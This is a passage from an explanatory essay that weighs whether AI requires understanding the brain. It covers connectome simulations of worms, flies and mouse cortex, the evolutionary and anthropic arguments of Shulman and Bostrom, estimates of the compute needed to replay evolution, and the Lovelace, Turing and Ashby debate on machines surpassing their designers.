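The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is the obvious place to test this view. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. As Zanichelli and colleagues recount, the map combined pieces of several worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. An ordinary home computer can now simulate a network of that size, but forty years after the map was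 published, nobody has emulated the worm.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls. Signals pass from its neurons to its body but not back, and the modellers had to estimate the properties of many ion channels from other species. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm sends signals both ways, and it moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. But it includes only 136 neurons, and its builders checked just five of them against electrical recordings. They adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The model doesn't cover searching for food, sleeping, or learning to avoid smells associated with harm, all of which real worms do.

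In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then used the connectome to predict the same responses, allowing for indirect connections between neurons as well as direct ones.

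Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones, but the overall agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time, the predictions scored below zero. Some neurons responded strongly when the wiring implied almost no response. The researchers then adjusted the strength of every connection on the map, and whether it excited or inhibited, to match the real responses as closely as possible, but the fit was still poor, though better than before.

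Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. One neuron, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner but excites it because it also releases a peptide. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* contains a draft map of these "wireless" connections, which form their own dense network. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

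Allen was right that structure is not enough. But the worm's modellers were held up by a lack of facts about the parts, not by the lack of a theory of worm intelligence. Randi's atlas, which was built by measuring the parts, predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did.

### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this wiring into a very simple working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires if it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties, taken from earlier research on flies. Software predicted from microscope images which chemical each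 neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits others. The team adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the true wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths. They then compared the model with living flies, activating 106 types of neuron one by one. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the 95 types for which it predicted no movement. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right about 92. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that make the proboscis extend.

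The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which probably frees the feeding circuit to act. But every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so inhibiting one changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through peptides, which they had left out of the model. When they blocked an enzyme that cells need to make peptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

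This is the best evidence so far for the copying view. The team did not build an account of feeding into the model, yet it identified most of the neurons that drive feeding. Besides the scan, however, the team relied on earlier measurements of how fly neurons behave, and on knowing which cells taste sugar and which one moves the proboscis. Extending a proboscis is also a brief, largely inborn response, so the result is little evidence that the same method could copy learning or planning.

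Another model from 2024 filled the gaps with a guess about what the circuit was for. According to 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report, Mason McGill and colleagues combined this guess with the wiring of the fly's visual system and had the network detect moving objects in videos. Its predictions of the activity of individual neurons then matched recordings from real flies. The model used a theory of the circuit's purpose to make up for missing facts about its parts, which is the reverse of copying a brain without understanding it.

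The field has remained centred on the fly in 2026. In September researchers published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which carries commands to the legs. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the count at about 166,000 neurons. In November, 许 reports, McGill's team presented a model that links the cord to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed activity much like that in living flies. Activating those neurons made the digital fly turn.

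Other demonstrations have attracted more attention than they deserve. In March the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain making a simulated body walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. After the September release, people posted videos of fly connectomes playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault found that most of the projects whose code he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly admitted that it could play only one track and made little use of what it saw.

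In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) describe a deliberately absurd experiment that shows why such videos prove little. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The worm has no legs, yet the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. With enough training of the translating network, almost any network may be able to drive a lifelike body.

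Zanichelli and colleagues separate simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like its author, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none. Shiu's team predicted what happens when an experimenter switches a neuron on or off, which is a much better test of emulation than watching a fly walk.

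### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which is 0.2% of the volume of the mouse's brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, roughly ten times as many synapses as a whole fly brain. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

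Researchers on the project also trained a neural network on recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of video that were not in its training data. But they fitted that model to the recordings instead of building it from the map, so its success does not show that the map could be turned into a working copy. No one could test the cube as Shiu's team tested the fly, either, because it has no complete path from the senses to the muscles. Models that try to reproduce mouse cortex in detail are still proofs of concept, and their builders use algorithms to infer much of the connectivity.

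Money now looks like the main obstacle to mapping the rest of the mouse's brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging. But physical limits make it extremely hard to observe every neuron at work in a living mammal, so maps of large brains will probably arrive long before matching records of their activity.

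They propose studying worms, zebrafish and flies until researchers can infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, and then applying those rules to mammals. This plan does seek a theory, but of neurons and synapses rather than of intelligence. Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute, whose *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, though probably not for a few decades.

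People could therefore copy a brain without explaining how it produces intelligence, but they would still need to know how its parts behave. How much work that saves depends largely on how varied the parts are. If neurons fall into a manageable number of types, researchers can measure a few of each and reuse the results, and the complexity brake will barely slow them. If each neuron differs in ways that matter, as Myers insisted, they will have to measure or infer the properties of billions. Shiu's team gave every neuron in a fly the same properties and still got most of one feeding circuit right. Nobody yet knows whether such a simplification would work for a human cortex.

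## The view that evolution shows understanding is unnecessary, and what repeating evolution would cost

Evolution produced the human brain without anyone steering it and without an existing brain to copy, starting from creatures that had no neurons. Writers who think AI need not wait for neuroscience often base their argument on this fact.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an early version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1976 that the several kinds of intelligence found in nature "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same". He compared them with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it.

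Chalmers bases the argument on two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. He supports the second premise by arguing that people should be able to do the same thing much faster because they have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked. He adds to both premises that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously", because an opponent might reply that it had outside help, followed a history too complicated to duplicate, or got extremely lucky. This addition makes the second premise harder to deny, and anyone who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck now has to reject the first. He claims only that the argument makes a reasonable initial case, and he admits that every path to AI, including artificial evolution, had disappointed its early enthusiasts.

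The argument does show that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it. Allen and Greaves could accept that and still expect no singularity by 2045, since a method that takes a billion years would be far too slow. They would dispute that people can go much faster than evolution did without first learning how the brain works.

### Two arguments from one fact

Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that people use evolution's success to support two arguments that share their first two steps.

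| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| 2 | If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution | The same |
| 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers | Before long, people will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, within a human timescale, all the selection in our evolutionary past |
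| 4 | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long | (no further step) |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long | People will be able to evolve human-level AI before long |

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first step as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The argument from problem difficulty then depends on the third step, which relies on confidence in engineers. Evolution cannot justify that confidence. And if we were confident that AI researchers could solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind evolution, the difficulty of evolving intelligence would be irrelevant.

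The argument from problem difficulty also leaves open how the engineers will succeed. They might do it by studying the brain, so supporters of the brain-first view can accept every step, as could Kurzweil, who expects engineers to take their algorithms from the brain. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms removes the need for understanding, because engineers would rely on a search to make the discovery, but that search would require an enormous amount of computing.

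Both arguments depend on the second step. Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" to mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. They call the alternative Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. In their example of this, evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets with life.

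### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We cannot conclude that intelligence evolves easily from the fact that human intelligence evolved. However small the chances, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, because the planets where it failed have nobody on them to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain situations contain observers. Similarly, a reporter who interviewed only lottery winners would learn nothing about the odds of winning.

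Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. One person, who knows all this, discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

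One rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is that observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among. If that class is everyone God created, an observer should think heads and tails equally likely before she learns her room number. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100, chance of being there if it landed tails. Finding herself there therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

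The other rule adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. She starts with the fair coin's even odds and multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in her position. Before she sees her number, 10 people would be in her position if the coin landed heads and 1,000 if it landed tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once she knows she is in the first ten rooms, the number is 10 either way, so the odds are even.

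| Rule | Probability of heads before she knows her room | Probability of heads after she finds she is in rooms 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning the room number multiplies the odds of heads by 100. The rules start from different odds because only SIA treats her own existence as evidence. SSA's answer also depends on the reference class, a weakness that SIA avoids. If she counts only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, SSA leaves the odds even.

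The two rules give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, everyone finds that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether it was hard or not, so our own existence is not evidence either way. Under SIA, there would be 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us if intelligence were non-hard, so the odds of the non-hard view relative to Hard Intelligence rise by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, the odds under SIA would still be 10<sup>976</sup> to one in favour of the non-hard view.

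SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and nobody has seen any aliens. Few observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly and almost everywhere. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude (factors of ten) rarer than once per solar system, but no rarer than that.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page about the paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, replied that this shows only the danger of playing with infinity. That may be true, but a rule that can override odds of a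 trillion trillion to one by counting observers is a poor one to rely on alone. Someone who doubts SIA would need to look at what evolution actually did.

### What octopuses and crows add

Our existence guarantees that whatever human intelligence required evolved on Earth at least once, but not that any of it evolved twice or in animals that are not our ancestors. Those cases can be evidence even under SSA. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which people did not need. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it here makes the second view 100 times as likely as the first.

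The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, bigger for their size than those of fish or reptiles, along with good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Evolution therefore produced complex learning and tool use several times from that wormlike ancestor, which it probably would not have done if the odds of doing so were one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

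Luck could still have played a part in three ways. First, octopus and crow brains may work in a way that does not scale up, just as a chess program cannot be extended into a general intelligence. Second, the common ancestor may have been very lucky. Nervous systems evolved only once, as far as the record shows. Eyes evolved many times in very different forms, but they all use proteins called opsins and some shared control genes that the ancestor already had. Third, only humans have gone from crow-level to human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence of luck than it looks, because humans wiped out the other hominids and became the dominant tool-users, which left other species little chance to do the same.

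Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, compares human-like intelligence with other products of evolution. Multicellular organisms evolved from single-celled ones at least 25 times, and flight evolved four times, but the merger of two simple cells that produced complex cells may have been a fluke. He puts human-like intelligence among the things that evolution does not readily repeat, and notes that biologists disagree about whether it was likely to appear at all.

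The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution that most Earth-like planets probably never produce intelligence. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, out of perhaps 5.5 billion in which the planet can support life. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for evolving intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared earlier, so Carter concluded that it is probably much longer.

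The economist Robin Hanson showed that the same timing limits how many unlikely steps there were. He imagines people trying to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from those who open all five in time. In the successful attempts, the hard locks all take roughly the same time, because anyone who spent ten hours on one would have run out of time. About as much time is left at the end as was spent on each hard lock. If evolution had needed dozens of improbable steps, we should therefore expect to have evolved just before Earth became uninhabitable.

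In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. If Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, intelligence evolved here after 80% of the available time had passed. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. With twenty steps, the figure falls to about 1%. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

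But the model limits how many hard steps there were, and gives almost no information about how hard each one was. A lock that takes a million years to open on average would look just like one that takes ten hours, so a single step could be enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

For AI, it matters where such a step occurred. If the lucky event was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because a computer needs neither. If it was the invention of the neuron, they already have simplified artificial neurons, though these may lack something important. The worst case for them is a lucky event between the first nervous systems and the human brain, but octopuses and crows are evidence against one for most of that stretch. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the second step of the two arguments and that SSA gives it mixed, "perhaps moderate", support.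 That seems fair, as long as the remaining stretch from crow to human did not require great luck.

### The cost of repeating evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms still depends on its third step, that people will soon have enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much is needed by counting neurons. In most genetic algorithms, scoring the candidates takes the most computation, and scoring a brain requires running it.

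The estimate assumes that 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That gives 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and a factor of ten for all other animals raises the total to 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.

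The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), while one with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies the realistic model's requirement by 1,000 to 10,000, while simulating neurons in groups reduces the simple model's by a factor of 100 to 1,000. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

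| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed for a one-year run | Total operations in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons treated in groups, cheapest case | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Many compartments, dearest case | 12 billion | 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

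Shulman and Bostrom give the range for a one-year run as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. Their upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one should be 10<sup>34</sup>. For 10<sup>31</sup> to be right, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one operation every 17 minutes. Yampolskiy (2018) reprinted the range uncorrected in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*

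The mistake makes their case look weaker than it is. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. They said that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would have been almost exactly enough to reach their printed lower figure. Reaching the corrected lower figure would take about 120 years, and the upper figure nearly 190.

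Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2020. It was one of six biological comparisons, or "anchors", that she used to forecast when AI would transform the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes her model as the most influential that forecasts AI from computing power, and gives its median date as around 2050.

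*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second. She multiplied this by 10<sup>21</sup> creatures alive at a time and by the 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first neurons, which gives 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast and meant it as a rough upper limit on what engineers would need.

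Her total is about a third of the corrected bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences roughly cancel. If each of her worms has 302 neurons, like *C. elegans*, her estimate assumes about a thirtieth as many neurons as theirs, but about thirty times as much computation per neuron as their least demanding neuron model.

#### The missing world

Sempere objects that Cotra counts the computation done by the brains but leaves out the world they lived in. Training a program to play Go requires simulating the board as well as the player, and evolving animals would likewise require simulating whatever they see, eat and run away from. He could not say how much computation this would add. A computer that runs the game Minecraft can do about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far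 beyond any supercomputer.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation his examples would take over the whole of evolution in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Running one Minecraft machine for a billion years takes 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and running an existing simulation of the atmosphere takes about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>.

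But one Minecraft machine serves a few players, and Cotra's population is 10<sup>21</sup> worms. If each worm needed its own machine, simulating the world would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> operations, fifty million times as many as simulating the brains. For the world to take no more computation than the brains, it could use at most 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second for each animal. That might be enough to simulate a simple dish for a worm, but probably not an environment where a crow can bend wire.

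At the far extreme, a blogger known as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as 10<sup>10</sup> people with 10<sup>28</sup> atoms each, multiplied by a million to include all other life and its surroundings, and by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. At one operation per atom per second, the total is 10<sup>60</sup> operations. They point out that this rate is far too low and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. Nobody has given a good reason to think that evolving intelligence requires simulating individual atoms.

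#### Sunlight, DNA and lifetimes

Ege Erdil tried to avoid guessing about worms by estimating how much computing the Sun's energy could have powered. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Erdil divided the energy that Earth receives by that minimum, then reduced the answer because living things are far less efficient than the limit allows and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. He arrived at 10<sup>36</sup> operations a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> in a billion years.

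Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the rates at which a human brain and a human body turn energy into computation. Their totals were 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> for the brain and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> for the body. Given such rough inputs, these totals effectively agree with Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt offer them as upper limits on what evolution computed, but simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. The Sun's energy therefore does not limit what a simulation would require.

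Yampolskiy uses estimates based on the amount of DNA in living things. One, by Mahoney, starts with 10<sup>37</sup> bits of DNA in all living cells, copied about once every 10<sup>6</sup> seconds for three billion years. That makes 10<sup>48</sup> copying operations, or about 10<sup>50</sup> operations if making RNA and proteins is included. Mahoney thought computers might become powerful enough to match this by about 2080, if the world's computing power grew tenfold every five years from 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. They would then run at about 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second, which is only as fast as evolution itself worked, so a replay started in 2080 would take another three billion years. To finish within a year, computers would have to be over nine orders of magnitude faster still, which would take nearly fifty more years of growth at the same rate.

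Most of that DNA belongs to bacteria, so the figure is a poor measure of the computation needed to evolve a brain. Yampolskiy also quotes a more useful figure: life has gone through only about 10<sup>12</sup> generations. A phone's processor takes more steps than that in an hour. Repeating evolution would take a lot of computation mainly because each generation contains so many creatures, and the simulation has to include what each of them does.

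Hannun observes that evolution took about 10<sup>9</sup> times as long as a person takes to learn, and argues from this that researchers should put more of their computing into evolution. He gives no total, but his factor allows a rough estimate. Cotra assumes that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>24</sup> in thirty years. Multiplying by 10<sup>9</sup> gives 10<sup>33</sup> operations. This total covers a single line of ancestors, all with human-sized brains, and leaves out every competitor that selection rejected. The difference between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> shows again how much of the computation comes from the size of the population.

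| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The Sun's energy, used as efficiently as a human body or brain | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Cotra | 10<sup>21</sup> worm-sized brains | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 10<sup>25</sup> neurons | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
| Erdil | The Sun's energy, reduced from the physical limit | 10<sup>45</sup> |
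| Mahoney | Copying DNA, and making RNA and proteins | 10<sup>48</sup> to 10<sup>50</sup> |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in every living thing | 10<sup>60</sup> |

These figures are all for a single planet where evolution succeeded. If Earth was lucky, someone repeating the process should expect to fail many times first. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thought allowing for this would add at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's total to 10<sup>47</sup>. He also argued that it might add nothing, because the abilities that matter may all have evolved within the last ten million years, and Hanson's model puts hard steps hundreds of millions of years apart. Under Hard Intelligence, no amount of computing would be enough.

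### What an engineer could leave out

An engineer would not have to repeat all of evolution's work, because much of it had nothing to do with intelligence. The first two columns below follow Shulman and Bostrom. The third adds what the engineer would have to know to make each saving.

| What evolution did | What an engineer could do instead | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented the chemistry that powers cells | Plug in the computer | None about brains |
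| Selected for many other traits, such as resistance to parasites | Score intelligence alone | How to recognise intelligence in its early forms |
| Killed many animals before learning could pay off | Give candidates time to learn | Very little |
| Got stuck on designs that no small change could improve | Search more widely, or set tests that get harder gradually | Which abilities lead to others |
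| Went on producing mutations that were always fatal | Avoid them, and learn from mutations with similar effects | Records of earlier runs |
| Tested each brain over a whole lifetime | Use short tests | Which tests predict general ability |
| Worked in the physical world | Build a simpler world that rewards reasoning | Which features of the world matter |

None of these ways to save computation requires a theory of how the brain produces intelligence. Several do require some knowledge of intelligence, and those may well save the most. An engineer who knew exactly which abilities lead to human-level thought could select for them with a short series of tests. Without that knowledge, the engineer might have to select for survival in a realistic world. Knowledge can therefore partly replace computing power, as it can in brain emulation. Yampolskiy points out that scoring candidates can be hard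 even for ordinary software. He doubts that anyone could write a fitness function for an operating system without using people as judges, which would slow every generation down.

Another way to shorten the search is to start from a later stage of evolution. Hannun reasons that a simple organism is easy to program but needs a long time to evolve intelligence, while a complex one is harder to program but needs less time. Adding the two difficulties together, he finds the best starting point at around the first large multicellular organisms, some 3.5 billion years after Earth formed. He based the complexity scores on his own judgement, so the date is only a suggestion. He would also let the encoding, the scoring and the rules of reproduction evolve along with the organisms. He warns that each assumption an engineer builds in reduces the search but may exclude the designs that would have worked.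 This applies to every row of the table.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that no one knew whether all this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that the reduction would be enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

### Compared with the training runs of 2026

Developers now train AI models with far more computing than anyone had in 2012. A round figure for training one large model in 2026 is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Repeating evolution would take far more computing than that, even if a training run took a hundred times as many operations.

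Cotra's total for evolution equals 10<sup>15</sup> (a million billion) training runs of the assumed size. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range is 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> training runs. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to ten billion runs, and saving 10 would reduce it to 100,000.

Reducing the computation by 25 orders of magnitude would leave only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which the fastest supercomputer of 2011 could perform in one second. If that were possible, someone experimenting with genetic algorithms ought to have evolved human-level intelligence by now, perhaps by accident. But Yampolskiy's 2018 survey found that nobody had evolved even non-trivial software from scratch. Either the possible reduction is much smaller than 25 orders of magnitude, or evolution took much more computation than Cotra estimated, or nobody yet knows how to achieve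 the reduction. In each case, repeating evolution is not feasible for now.

Training today's models takes an amount of computation much closer to that of a single human upbringing than to that of evolution. On Cotra's figure for the brain, a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of thirty, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations equals a hundred upbringings. Developers have not repeated evolution or anything like it. They found a method that needs less computation, partly because the models learn from text that evolved brains had already written.

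This supports the argument from problem difficulty, which requires only that engineers can find a workable design without extreme difficulty, whether or not they repeat evolution. They have built today's language models with a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's total. These models may still lack abilities that evolution gave to people, but the amount of computation needed to repeat evolution is no longer a good reason to think that engineers cannot supply them.

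## The view that a machine cannot go beyond its designer

The amount of computing needed to repeat evolution matters only if a search can find something that nobody put into it. An old objection is that it can't, because every machine is designer-limited, meaning it can do or find only what its designer knew or built in. On this view, no program could become more intelligent than its programmers, however much computing it used, so engineers would have to know how intelligence works before they could build it. The human brain is the obvious place to learn that.

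### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made the best-known early statement of this view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To discourage exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

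In another note, Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out before, as long as someone knew the series of operations. It could therefore give people answers they did not already have. One of her examples was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers describing the disturbances in its orbit, and their results agreed exactly on only about a third of them. Lovelace thought the engine would remove the most common source of such errors.

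Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this view "Lady Lovelace's Objection". One of his replies was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully what they would do. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a long multiplication can also surprise a careless person. His better reply was that the objection assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it, which is false. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best opening move, and programmers can know every line of a program without knowing what it will find.

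Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to often know very little about what went on inside it. He compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster. But he saw that a dishonest teacher could still keep such a machine from going beyond its designer. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his warning that a teacher could easily arrange the machine's experiences so that its structure grew into "a previously intended form". Turing called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

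### Ashby's two stages

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), addressed this question in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his reprinted papers, Ashby's answer was that the machine can outplay its designer if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. Its design then comes from both the person who built it and the environment that sends it information. This also undermines an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it.

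In 1956 Ashby described a machine for amplifying intelligence. He reasoned that producing ideas is easy, since any random process will eventually produce every possible answer, and that selecting the right one is difficult. He then imagined a critic objecting that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer.

Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys and might have said that no machine could deliver more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running without violating conservation of energy, because the process has two stages. The stoker's small effort puts coal into the furnace, and the coal then supplies the power.

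Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits because 2<sup>15.6</sup> is about 50,000. Ashby's one-bit choice has directed his secretary's much larger selection.

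The secretary gets the information Ashby lacks from the directory. Without a directory, the secretary could still ring numbers until Green answered, which would take much longer, but the information would again come from outside. The critic is therefore right that a machine cannot select well without information about the answer, but wrong to assume that all of it must come from the designer.

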